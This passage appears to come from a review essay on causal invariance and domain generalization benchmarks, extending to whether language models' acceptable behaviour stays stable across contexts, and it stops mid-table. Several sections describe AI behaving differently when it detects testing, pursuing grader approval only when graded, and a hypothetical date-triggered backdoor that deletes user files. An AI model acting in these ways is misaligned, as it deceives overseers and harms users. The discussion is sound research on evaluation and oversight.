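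Their ERM baseline also beat the best published results on all four collections where they compared the two, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on pictures of office and household objects. They suspect this was due to a larger network, more varied image distortions during training and careful tuning. Some earlier gains over ERM may therefore have come from weak baselines, although the other methods might also improve with more tuning.

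WILDS, another benchmark from the same period, collects naturally occurring shifts, for example in satellite images and wildlife photographs. *Accuracy on the Line* tested a wide range of models on both kinds of images and on several other image tasks. Models that were more accurate under the training conditions were nearly always more accurate under the new ones. If this held everywhere, improving accuracy under the training conditions would be the best way to prepare for new ones.

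These comparisons are several years old, but the ranking has changed little. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that their network, which extracts object and environment features in separate branches, compares favourably with leading methods on DomainBed. They still describe ERM as competitive with most of the more elaborate methods. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) proposed a new penalty because, they wrote, IRM and its variants often fail to beat well-tuned ERM.

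### Causal features in sixteen tabular tasks

IRM might do badly on images because its penalty is hard to train, even if the causal idea behind it is right. Nastl and Hardt tested the idea more directly in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They took tables with named columns, chose the causal ones by hand, and trained ordinary models on them.

They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with at least one environment set aside for testing. After reading the research on each subject and consulting a medical practitioner, they sorted the features as follows:

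- A causal feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones, along with features that plausibly affect the label or that influence it while also being influenced by it.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the label. Only five tasks had any.

In predicting diabetes, for example, sex, education, marital status and former smoking counted as causal. Obesity, diet and current smoking were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. Of the 25 features, four were causal and 17 were arguably causal. The environments in this task were racial groups.

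Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models, including neural networks and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They tuned every model only on data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, within statistical error, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one. The arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as the causal ones in all 16. The gap between feature sets varied a lot across tasks. In the diabetes task, every feature set gave roughly 83% accuracy in the new environment, while in predicting income, accuracy ranged from about 60% to 80%.

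Using only causal features generally did not reduce the loss of accuracy in the new environment. The loss was significantly smaller with all the features in seven tasks, and clearly smaller with only the causal features in one, hospital mortality. In that task, the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Models restricted to causal features did essentially this in seven of the 16 tasks.

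Most surprisingly, adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones raised accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks, even though the anti-causal features alone did extremely badly there in two of them.

Automatic methods did no better than hand-picking the features. In the eight tasks with enough training environments to use them, none of IRM, V-REx and three related methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, an older method for inferring causal graphs, returned causes in four of 14. One of the causes it returned for unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an effect.

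Since the sorting relied on judgement, Nastl and Hardt checked whether a sorting mistake could explain the results. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. None of these feature sets clearly beat the full set except in one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in the new environment rose when they removed the feature recording which skill the question tested, although the skill surely affects the answer. They have no explanation for this, but a cause whose effect differs between environments would behave this way.

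### IRM and V-REx on larger and smaller feature sets

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy et al., ICLR 2026) compares training methods using the same sorting of features. The table gives each method's average accuracy in new environments on a selection of these tasks.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
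| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

All five methods did about three to seven points better with all the features than with only the causal ones. But three of the five did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all the features, so the table supports only part of Nastl and Hardt's finding. The table is also a weak test of what each method can achieve, because each figure is an average over five random settings instead of the result for the best one.

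A second experiment on five tasks did tune the settings, using accuracy in the training environments. The ordinary network reached 80.9% accuracy in new environments and IRM reached 65.5%. The results for individual tasks suggest that IRM had mostly stopped using the inputs. On food stamps, income and unemployment, its accuracy was the same to two decimal places in all five runs, as it would be if it always predicted one label. On diabetes, its accuracy in the training environments averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points. About 87% of people in the data are healthy, so IRM would get exactly these figures if it labelled everyone healthy in two runs and everyone diabetic in the other three.

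IRM is known to fail this way because a constant prediction can satisfy its constraint. The 15-point gap therefore reflects a breakdown in training and is weak evidence about the value of stable features. The breakdown isn't inevitable, since Nastl and Hardt found that IRM typically performed between their causal and arguably causal models.

Boosted trees had the highest accuracy in the table. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, also report that methods designed for new environments often underperform on real tabular data, and that boosting performs better when hidden variables change.

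### Why using all the features works so well

These results are consistent with the theorem that the causal predictor minimizes worst-case risk, because the tasks measure average accuracy under whatever shift happened to occur. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. The results for anti-causal features also fit this explanation, because an effect of the label is still useful for prediction if its relation to the label weakens but doesn't reverse.

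Nastl and Hardt also argue that if one environment is a reweighted version of another, with the same cases at different positive frequencies, the same classifier makes the fewest errors in both. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs (covariate shift), but may not be otherwise. In the earlier influenza example, the second clinic was a reweighted version of the first, yet the best diagnosis for a feverish patient changed. Liu and colleagues found that changes in P(Y|X) are common in tables of social and economic data, so the argument covers only some of these tasks. However, even when P(Y|X) changes, the best yes-or-no answer changes only if the probability crosses one half.

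Missing causes are a more serious problem. In predicting hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt classed five of 7,491 features as causal. Five features cannot describe how ill a patient is, and a predictor that lacks major causes of the label is not guaranteed to be stable. Predictions improved greatly from causal to arguably causal features, as one would expect if the stricter set omitted real causes. The robustness checks cover the misclassification of a single feature, but not causes missing from the data.

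When a cause is unrecorded, another feature can stand in for it. Reddy and colleagues make this their main explanation and illustrate it with simulations. Here is a simplified version:

```
U ← μ + noise          (hidden)
X ← 0.3·U + noise
Y ← X − 2·U + noise
W ← U + noise
```

All noise terms are independent with variance 1. The mean μ is −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. W is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. Y rises with X within each training environment but falls with X in the pooled data, because the environment with higher values of X has much lower values of Y. The table shows the mean squared error in two new environments.

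| Predictor | Error at μ = 0 | Error at μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X with its causal slope of 1 | 5 | 69 |
| Regression on X | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| Regression on X and W | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Regression on X and U | 1 | 1 |

W removes most of the error at μ = 4 because it carries information about U. A predictor that used only the recorded cause, X, would have a much larger error. The benefit depends on W continuing to track U. If W became pure noise, the error of the third predictor at μ = 4 would rise to about 62, well above that of the regression on X alone.

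The example shows that this can happen, but Reddy and colleagues' evidence that it explains the benchmark results is weaker. They estimated how much information the environment provides about the label once the inputs are known, and got values near 2 for seven of eight datasets. The estimates are unreliable, because this quantity cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no label. A change in the label's mechanism would also produce a positive value, even without a hidden variable. Their lists of possible hidden causes came from GPT-4o, so they are only suggestions to investigate.

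They also present a theorem implying that, when there is a hidden common cause, features carry as much information about the label in the pooled data as they do within environments. This isn't true in general. If the label equals a coin toss in one environment and its opposite in the other, the toss determines the label within each environment but doesn't help predict it in the pooled data. They use the theorem to argue for learning a separate relation in each environment, but a user who does this must still work out which relation holds in a new environment.

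Another explanation is that causal effects themselves vary. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists rarely expect them to be universal. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching results in Tennessee, but did so much less in California. Where effects vary like this, there is no particular reason to expect the causal predictor to be more stable than others. This fits Haavelmo's view that autonomy is a matter of degree.

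### Whether the benchmarks can reveal a benefit

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM can succeed on most popular benchmarks because their test environments do not make environment-dependent features harmful. These benchmarks therefore cannot show the benefit of removing such features.

In Arjovsky's three-variable example, ERM beat the causal predictor when β stayed within its training range but did worse at β = −10. So either predictor could rank first on a benchmark, depending on the test environment.

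If a benchmark's shift makes environment-dependent features misleading, the models that rely on them most should have high accuracy in the training conditions and low accuracy in the new ones. A strong positive correlation between the two accuracies, as in *Accuracy on the Line*, is therefore a sign that the benchmark does not test whether models avoid such features. Salaudeen and colleagues prove conditions under which a shift is a valid test, and find that most leading benchmarks show the positive correlation. The DomainBed results fit their argument, since IRM had a large advantage only on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses.

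Even Colored MNIST stops being a hard test if the training data already include an environment where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to the dataset. Accuracy in the original reversed environment stayed far below the typical level when colour in the added environment agreed with the label as in most of the others, but most of this gap closed when the added environment was also reversed.

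Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages can hide the harm from relying on these features. Users may therefore have reason to give up some accuracy to avoid them, even if naturally occurring shifts rarely seem to lower the accuracy of models that use them. Suppose one model is 70% accurate on seven tenths of the new pictures and 60% accurate on the rest, while a second model with better training accuracy scores 90% and 40%. The second model has higher overall accuracy, at 75% compared with 67%, but is much worse on the smaller group.

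OODSelect searches a test set for groups of examples on which models that are more accurate in training conditions tend to be less accurate in new ones. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, sometimes covering over half of the test set. Because the method looks for this pattern, finding some examples that fit is weak evidence by itself. The size of the groups and the recognizable content shared by their examples are stronger evidence.

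The dispute is partly about what a benchmark is for. Someone who expects future shifts to resemble those in the existing datasets has good reason to use ERM with all the features. But these datasets give little information about shifts that reverse a relation, and such shifts occur. In one case, networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals placed in their X-ray images. Nastl and Hardt say the burden of proof is on supporters of causal methods to supply real datasets on which the methods succeed. They name candidates, including the camera-trap photographs and predictions of hospital mortality across a change in the hospital's record-keeping software.

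### Stable features that the last layer misuses

Two studies from 2022 suggest that ordinary training, without methods such as IRM, often learns the stable features but gives them too little weight in the last layer.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, a dataset in which about 95% of the training pictures show a bird on its usual background. They tested the networks on pictures with backgrounds and on pictures with plain grey behind the bird. The table gives accuracy for the worst-performing group of pictures.

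| Training pictures | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognize the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had learned what the birds look like, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

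The proposed remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer on a small set of pictures in which background and bird are unrelated. It matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests with much less computation.

The networks in the table were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they were trained on the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves, with an easy digit on top and a harder object below. When the digit always agreed with the label, the network had 0% accuracy on images whose halves disagreed. A new last layer could still classify the lower half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It did much worse if the lower half showed a car or truck, which is far harder to recognize than a digit. When the digit agreed with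 the label 99% of the time, training a new last layer worked for all three kinds of object. Networks can therefore fail to learn stable features, but in these tests that happened only when the correlation was perfect and the difference in difficulty was large.

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) trained a network with ERM on the training environments in DomainBed, froze all but the last layer, and fitted a new last layer to data that included examples from the test environment. This improved on the best existing results by about 10 to 15 percentage points. The network usually performed nearly as well as one whose layers were all trained with access to the test environment, but in a few cases it was about five points worse.

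Both experiments use data that the original problem rules out, either examples from the new environment or examples in which the misleading correlation is absent. They show that good last layers exist for features learned by ERM, but not how to find one without such data. Refitting the last layer is still effective and takes little compute if a few labelled examples can be collected from the new environment.

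For those who cannot, Rosenfeld and colleagues propose rescaling the features so that they have the same averages and covariances in each environment, then fitting a single linear rule. This matched or beat earlier methods on frozen features. Several of those methods had lost to ERM when used to train whole networks, but often beat it when used to train only the last layer. A likely reason, as with Wald and colleagues' two-stage method, is that a last layer alone overfits less.

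### What large-scale pretraining changes

Pretraining a network on a large general collection of data before adapting it to a task makes these benchmark results harder to interpret. DomainBed started most of its networks from ImageNet weights, so they had already seen many more kinds of pictures than the listed training environments contained. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task leaves out pretrained weights, which may leak information about the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had asked why anyone should expect a network trained only on realistic photographs to classify cartoons. A network that saw cartoons during pretraining does not face that problem, so its success is not evidence of invariance.

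Pretrained models still needed adaptation in the 2022 experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a last layer fitted to features from pretraining alone did not reliably perform well, even when it was fitted with data from the test environment. The features became good enough only after further training on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues found that large networks trained on ImageNet still relied on background and texture, and that refitting the last layer reduced this reliance within minutes on a single processor.

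Much larger models are trained on data from far more environments, which should help with unfamiliar backgrounds but not with misleading correlations in the pretraining data. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen disputes the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. The low scores of recent vision-language models on the test built from GPT-4o's mistakes support his view. Accuracy on a familiar benchmark doesn't show whether such a model relies on stable features, because the pretraining data may have included similar pictures.

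## What an invariance assumption would have to say about a general-purpose model

The methods described so far predict one label, such as an animal's species, from one kind of input. The language models behind chatbots and coding agents write programs, answer medical questions and operate other software, and nobody can list in advance what people will ask of them. Developers can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so any claim about how a model will behave on the rest needs an assumption about what stays the same.

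### Stating the assumption

Let x be everything the model receives: the user's request, earlier messages, the developer's instructions and the output of any tools. Split x into r, the features that should affect whether a response is acceptable, and c, everything else. Wording, language, setting and signs of being tested would usually belong to c. Let A be 1 if the response is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The assumption is then

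P(A = 1 | r, c) = P(A = 1 | r)

for every r and c that may occur together. It has the same form as the hypothesis that invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests, with A as the label and r as the stable features.

The equation concerns whether a response is acceptable, so the responses themselves can differ between settings. A question in French should get an answer in French, and that answer can be just as good as the English one. The equation sets no standard of quality, so a model that gives dangerous advice half the time in every setting satisfies it.

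An invariance assumption lets people use failure rates measured in one setting to predict failures in another. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of short questions and 5% of long coding tasks, and coding tasks make up 1% of the tests but 20% of real use. Under the assumption, one can reweight the two rates to match real use, as under covariate shift, and the predicted overall failure rate rises from 0.15% to 1.08%.

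In practice the two sides of the equation will differ slightly, and the tolerance for that difference has to be small compared with the failure rates that matter. A tolerance of one percentage point, for example, would allow a failure rate of 0.1% in testing to become 1.1% in use.

The hardest part is deciding what belongs to r. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may deserve a full answer in a hospital's software and a more careful one in a homework helper for children, so the setting sometimes matters. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) collects what philosophers and physicists have written about this choice. According to Bas van Fraassen, choosing the relevant features of a problem amounts to choosing which changes leave it essentially the same. Eugene Wigner gave the example of a falling body, whose motion depends on its initial position and velocity but not on the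 lighting. Robert Nozick thought that nobody can know beforehand which changes are irrelevant, and that scientists work it out as they go.

Experiments cannot fully settle what belongs in r, as they could in Wigner's case, because r contains whatever *ought* to make a difference, and that is partly a question of values. If r includes every detail of the input, the equation is true but useless, since no two inputs share the same r. If r leaves out something that should matter, a well-behaved model would violate the equation.

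### Three things that might be invariant

The claim that a model's good behavior is stable could refer to the process that makes an answer right, the judgments of whoever grades the model during training, or the network's rule for turning inputs into outputs.

The process that makes an answer right is often very stable. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 in every language, and whether a program meets its specification does not depend on who asked for it. Laws and current events vary by place and date, but r can include both. However, this stability is a fact about the world, and a network can still learn something other than the stable process, as the cow classifiers showed.

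Graders' judgments matter because developers usually refine a language model by rewarding responses that people or other models score highly. These scores may not be stable. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that evaluations can undergo covariate shift when the outputs or the human raters differ between the laboratory and real use.

Graders can also agree everywhere and still reward the wrong thing. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give the example of employment ratings, which partly reflect how managers supervise and evaluate people, so a rating can accurately record something other than performance. Fokoué lists length, bullet points and a confident tone as features that reward models (models trained to predict people's ratings) wrongly score as quality. If graders in every training environment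 prefer a confident tone, the relation between tone and reward is stable, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) gives no grounds for rejecting it.

The network's mapping from inputs to responses is trivially invariant. As long as the weights and sampling settings stay fixed, the distribution of responses to a given x is the same in every environment. Only the frequencies of the inputs change, so covariate shift holds exactly. But this is equally true of a network that works normally until its input mentions a date after 2027 and then deletes the user's files.

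Fixed weights guarantee that the network has a definite response distribution for an input nobody has tried, but knowing that the weights are fixed isn't enough to predict that distribution. The useful assumption is that the rule ignores c. This is an assumption about the shape of a function, like the earlier one that a function continues as a straight line outside the training support, and fixed weights are not evidence for it.

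Even the trivial invariance no longer holds for someone who sees only part of x. If a company rewrites its chatbot's hidden instructions, the same question from a user may get a different answer. Because the user can't see the instructions, which are one cause of the answer, the mechanism seems to have changed when it hasn't.

### Environments, further training and the number of cues

Most of the methods need varied, labelled environments, which are easier to obtain for general-purpose models than for most image datasets. Lopez-Paz suggests treating the context of a question as its environment, for example a persona, an academic discipline or a language. Developers can produce and label thousands of such contexts. He also warns that contexts written by a single model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal the effects of framing, but not errors that run through the whole training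 corpus. Every artificial context is also a test, so comparing them cannot reveal a difference between tests and real use. Records of real conversations can reveal such a difference if somebody judges them by the same standard as the tests.

Invariant causal prediction also requires that nobody intervenes on the mechanism that produces the label. For model behavior, that mechanism is the network, so the condition holds for one fixed version and fails whenever developers train the model further. Test results from before an update are evidence about a different mechanism. Most updates may change little, but that has to be assumed separately.

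*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly generalization can fail. The researchers trained a small language model to imitate two characters in equal proportion. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions marked A and refuses the same questions when they are marked B, while "Bob" does the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers only on questions marked A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on those marked B. Rewarding correct answers only on questions marked B had the reverse effect.

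The reward compared the two characters only on questions marked A, where Alice scores higher, so training made the model answer as Alice everywhere. For an idealized version of this process, the researchers also prove that if several characters tie for the highest training reward, the ones that were more common at the start become even more common, whatever they do on other inputs. The experiment shows that success on the training tasks can rise while behavior elsewhere collapses, even when the model is able to do well on both. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers planted the two characters deliberately.

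The linear guarantees for IRM require more environments than environment-dependent features. Nobody knows how many such features a prompt has, but candidates include its language, length, formatting, spelling, names, dates and tools. Even if there were only 30, the guarantees would not cover neural networks, which are not linear and can respond to combinations of cues. Thirty yes-or-no cues have about 1.07 billion combinations. If all are equally common and the model misbehaves on just one, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. (The nonlinear failure theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues relies on a similar kind of hidden exception.)

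This calculation is a worst case, because training may rarely produce such narrow exceptions. Lopez-Paz also discusses the more optimistic scaling hypothesis, which holds that enough data would cover every correlation in every environment, so an explicit principle of invariance would be unnecessary. He replies that new environments keep arising, so some inputs will always be unlike the training data.

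### A bound for inputs outside the tested support

Suppose tested inputs fail 0.1% of the time, and 5% of the inputs in deployment lie outside the tested support. Suppose also that the other 95% fail at the tested rate. Without any assumption about the untested inputs, their failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall failure rate is therefore at least

0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095%

and at most

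0.95 × 0.1% + 5% = 5.095%.

If a share u of deployment inputs is untested and the tested failure rate is f, the overall failure rate lies between (1 − u)f and (1 − u)f + u. The width of this range is always u, so more tests of the same kind cannot narrow it. With u at 5%, the upper limit would be 5% even if the tested inputs never failed. With f at 0.1%, u would have to fall to about 0.1% to lower the upper limit to 0.2%.

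An assumption about the untested inputs narrows the range much faster. If the model fails on them at most ten times as often as on the tested ones, the upper limit drops to 0.145%. If the invariance assumption holds exactly and the untested inputs contain the same kinds of requests, the overall rate is 0.1%. The assumption, rather than the tests, therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between 5.095% and 0.1%.

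The failure rate measured in testing is also uncertain, but more testing reduces this uncertainty. If about 3,000 random tests produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate on inputs drawn the same way is below 0.1%.

The 5% figure is harder to justify. Almost every long conversation is unique, so strictly speaking, nearly all deployment inputs lie outside the tested support and the bound is uninformative. To get a number like 5%, someone has to group inputs into types and count a type as tested if the tests include some examples of it. That already assumes that differences within a type do not matter, which is a small version of the invariance assumption.

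When the evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified at every value in the range. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable for a program that drafts letters for a person to check but not for one that makes payments on its own, so the same test results could justify using the model for letters but not for payments.

### Tests that a model can recognize

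The bound assumes that inputs of a tested type fail as often in real use as in tests. This is false if the model's behavior depends on signs that it is being tested. In ICP's terms, the environment would then be a direct cause of the label, and the relation could be stable only if r included those signs.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. The bridge over the lava has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the deployment layouts. One possible agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Both pass every test. A third agent relies on the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. This third agent is merely fragile, while the second uses the guardrails to pursue a different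 objective, and test results alone do not distinguish the two.

Santos-Grueiro proves the general point that if two models behave identically on everything a test can observe, the test cannot distinguish them, however differently they behave elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definitions. A more informative result limits the size of the difference:

V ≤ √(2·I)

Here V is the largest difference between testing and deployment in the probability of any behavior. I measures how much the model's input reveals about whether the model is being tested. It is the mutual information between the two, in nats. The formula assumes that testing and deployment are equally common.

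If the best possible guess from the input about whether it is a test is right 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.2, so a behavior that occurs in 1% of tests could occur in up to 21% of real cases. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points would require the best possible guess to be right at most 50.05% of the time. This standard is hard to meet because the input includes the request itself, and people in real use seldom ask for quite the same things as testers. The bound is only an upper limit on the difference in behavior, since even a model that can recognize a test perfectly may behave the same way in it as in real use.

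### Robust agents must have learned how their environment works

The strongest theoretical case for expecting general-purpose models to generalize well comes from theorems about what capable agents must know. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. They measure decision quality by regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one.

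A simplified example shows how the proof works. An agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether a crop will fail. A researcher wants to find out what the agent has learned about p, the probability that the crop fails in a drought. She tells the agent that she will cause a drought with probability q and otherwise keep the crop healthy. The crop then fails with probability q·p, so the best prediction changes from "healthy" to "fails" when q·p passes one half. If the agent changes its prediction at q = 0.625, its decisions imply that p is 0.8.

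Richens and Everitt combine many such interventions to recover the causal graph and all its probabilities for the variables that affect the score. This works in almost all environments, however the agent was built or trained. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Their method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as getting a door to open at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice reveals how likely it must take the door to be to open. If the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability,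 the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. The paper proves that no such recovery is possible for agents that care only about the next step.

The 2025 theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, fixed probabilities, and an agent that never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results for agents that do well on average but not necessarily on every goal. Average-case results matter because real agents fail completely at some tasks. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, Richens and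 colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals.

According to these results, a model that really works under a wide range of new conditions must contain much of the information in a causal model, including information about the process that makes answers correct. This is evidence against the view that a capable model could be only a collection of shallow associations.

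### What the theorems assume

The premises of the 2024 theorem are strong. The agent must have low regret under every mixture of a broad class of interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe. Its decisions must not affect the environment, which excludes most of what a coding agent does. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this condition. The agent is also told which shift has occurred, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because coping with unannounced shifts is harder and requires at least as much knowledge.

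Whether training on text can produce such a model is a separate question. Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. Fokoué argues that systems trained only on passively collected data cannot answer questions about interventions. But text also describes experiments and their results. Judea Pearl says he had not taken this into account, in a 2023 interview quoted by Lopez-Paz.

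The more serious limitation is that the theorems infer the agent's knowledge from its good performance across many conditions. Someone who wants to know whether a model will behave acceptably in new conditions cannot assume that it performs well there, which would assume the answer if the score measured acceptable behavior.

The agent's knowledge does not determine its goals either. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model of the environment is enough to find the best decisions for any score that depends on the variables in the model. For example, someone who knows pharmacology can use it to choose a dose that cures or one that kills. A general-purpose model that has learned both what its users need and what its graders reward could use that knowledge to serve either. Richens and colleagues also say their theorem shows that the agent has a world model, but not how the agent uses it.

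Greater competence can make behavior depend more on context. Nayebi proves that if two situations look the same at the moment but require opposite choices, an agent with low regret must remember which one it is in. If one kind of response scores best in tests and another scores best elsewhere, a model must keep track of the difference to do well in both. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

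### Whether a stable goal would be enough

The invariant mechanism could be the model's goal. A chess program's moves differ from game to game, but it predictably tries to win, even from a position that nobody has seen before. If training gave a model a stable goal of helping people without harming them, its behavior might stay acceptable in contexts where its wording and tactics change completely. Such a goal would explain generalization to inputs far from any that were tested, which consistency across paraphrases would not.

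Predicting behavior from a goal also requires knowing what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is for patients to recover, and it has exact data on how often each treatment works in its training population, overall and at each level of blood pressure. A separate drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at a level that 40% of them had before. Two causal models fit all the observations. In one, the first treatment now works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who knows the AI's goal but not which model it believes can't tell which treatment it will choose.

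Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows only that some mechanism has changed, but not how, its past behavior doesn't rule out any of its possible decisions. More specific information about the shift, or experience in several environments, can make the AI more predictable.

An unknown goal makes prediction harder still. Training rewards whatever the developers measure, and the AI may have acquired a different goal that only correlated with that measure. The AI's preference for the second treatment can be expressed as the success rate it expects from that treatment minus the rate it expects from the first, on a scale from −1 to 1. If its goal is exactly what the doctors measure, this preference cannot be lower than −0.4. If the AI's own standard is met in at least 90% of the cases that the doctors count as successes, the lower limit is −0.64. If nobody knows how the AI's standard relates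 to the doctors' measure, the lower limit is −1, and past behavior provides no information.

A stable goal can also produce behavior that changes with context. An agent whose only goal is to get high marks from its graders would behave well whenever it expected grading and might not otherwise. Its behavior would violate the invariance assumption even though its goal stayed the same, because the chance of an acceptable response would depend on signs of being tested. A stable goal therefore supports the assumption only if it is the right goal, and tests that the agent can recognize are poor evidence that it is.

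A model may also have no single goal. The model that Barzdukas and colleagues built answered sometimes as Alice and sometimes as Bob, and brief training on one kind of prompt changed which one appeared. Anyone predicting such a model's behavior from a stable goal would first have to predict which character will respond to a new prompt, and that may depend on details of context that the assumption treats as irrelevant.

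## Evidence on whether language models behave consistently across contexts

A model that fails on 30% of requests in every context satisfies the invariance assumption as well as one that fails on 0.1% in every context, because the assumption sets no standard of quality. Ordinary tests would show which of the two is better. A model that fails on 0.1% of requests written as prose but on 30% of the same requests laid out like computer code violates the assumption, because its behavior depends on the format. Testers who used only prose would mistake it for the model that fails on 0.1% in every context.

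### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Tests of ability are a natural place to look for consistency, because most factual questions have one right answer however they are worded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family has one original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout.

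The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each succeeded at least once in every family of questions. When a family counted only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and variations, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the largest gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

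Part of this drop would occur even if context made no difference. A model with a 97% chance of success on every try, whatever the wording, gets four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Such a model satisfies the invariance assumption. Only failures that concentrate in particular variations are evidence against invariance, and the combined score does not distinguish those from random failures. Some variations may also be inherently harder, for instance if a new layout partly hides an object.

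The scores also overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Models can be very consistent when they answer questions about values. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with people. When a question was reworded without changing its meaning, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. This shows that the answers are stable, but not that they are acceptable or that the models act on them. A model can also repeat its answers and still contradict itself. Scout, the model that scored about 90%, gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 93% of the time, but contradicted itself on about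 21% of questions with opposite meanings.

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that this reasoning made models more sensitive to irrelevant text. They gave two sizes of the Qwen3 model problems from a 2024 mathematics competition in their original form, with nonsense text added, or wrapped in a nested scenario. The table shows accuracy without reasoning and with up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning.

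| Model | Reasoning | Original | Nonsense added | Nested scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
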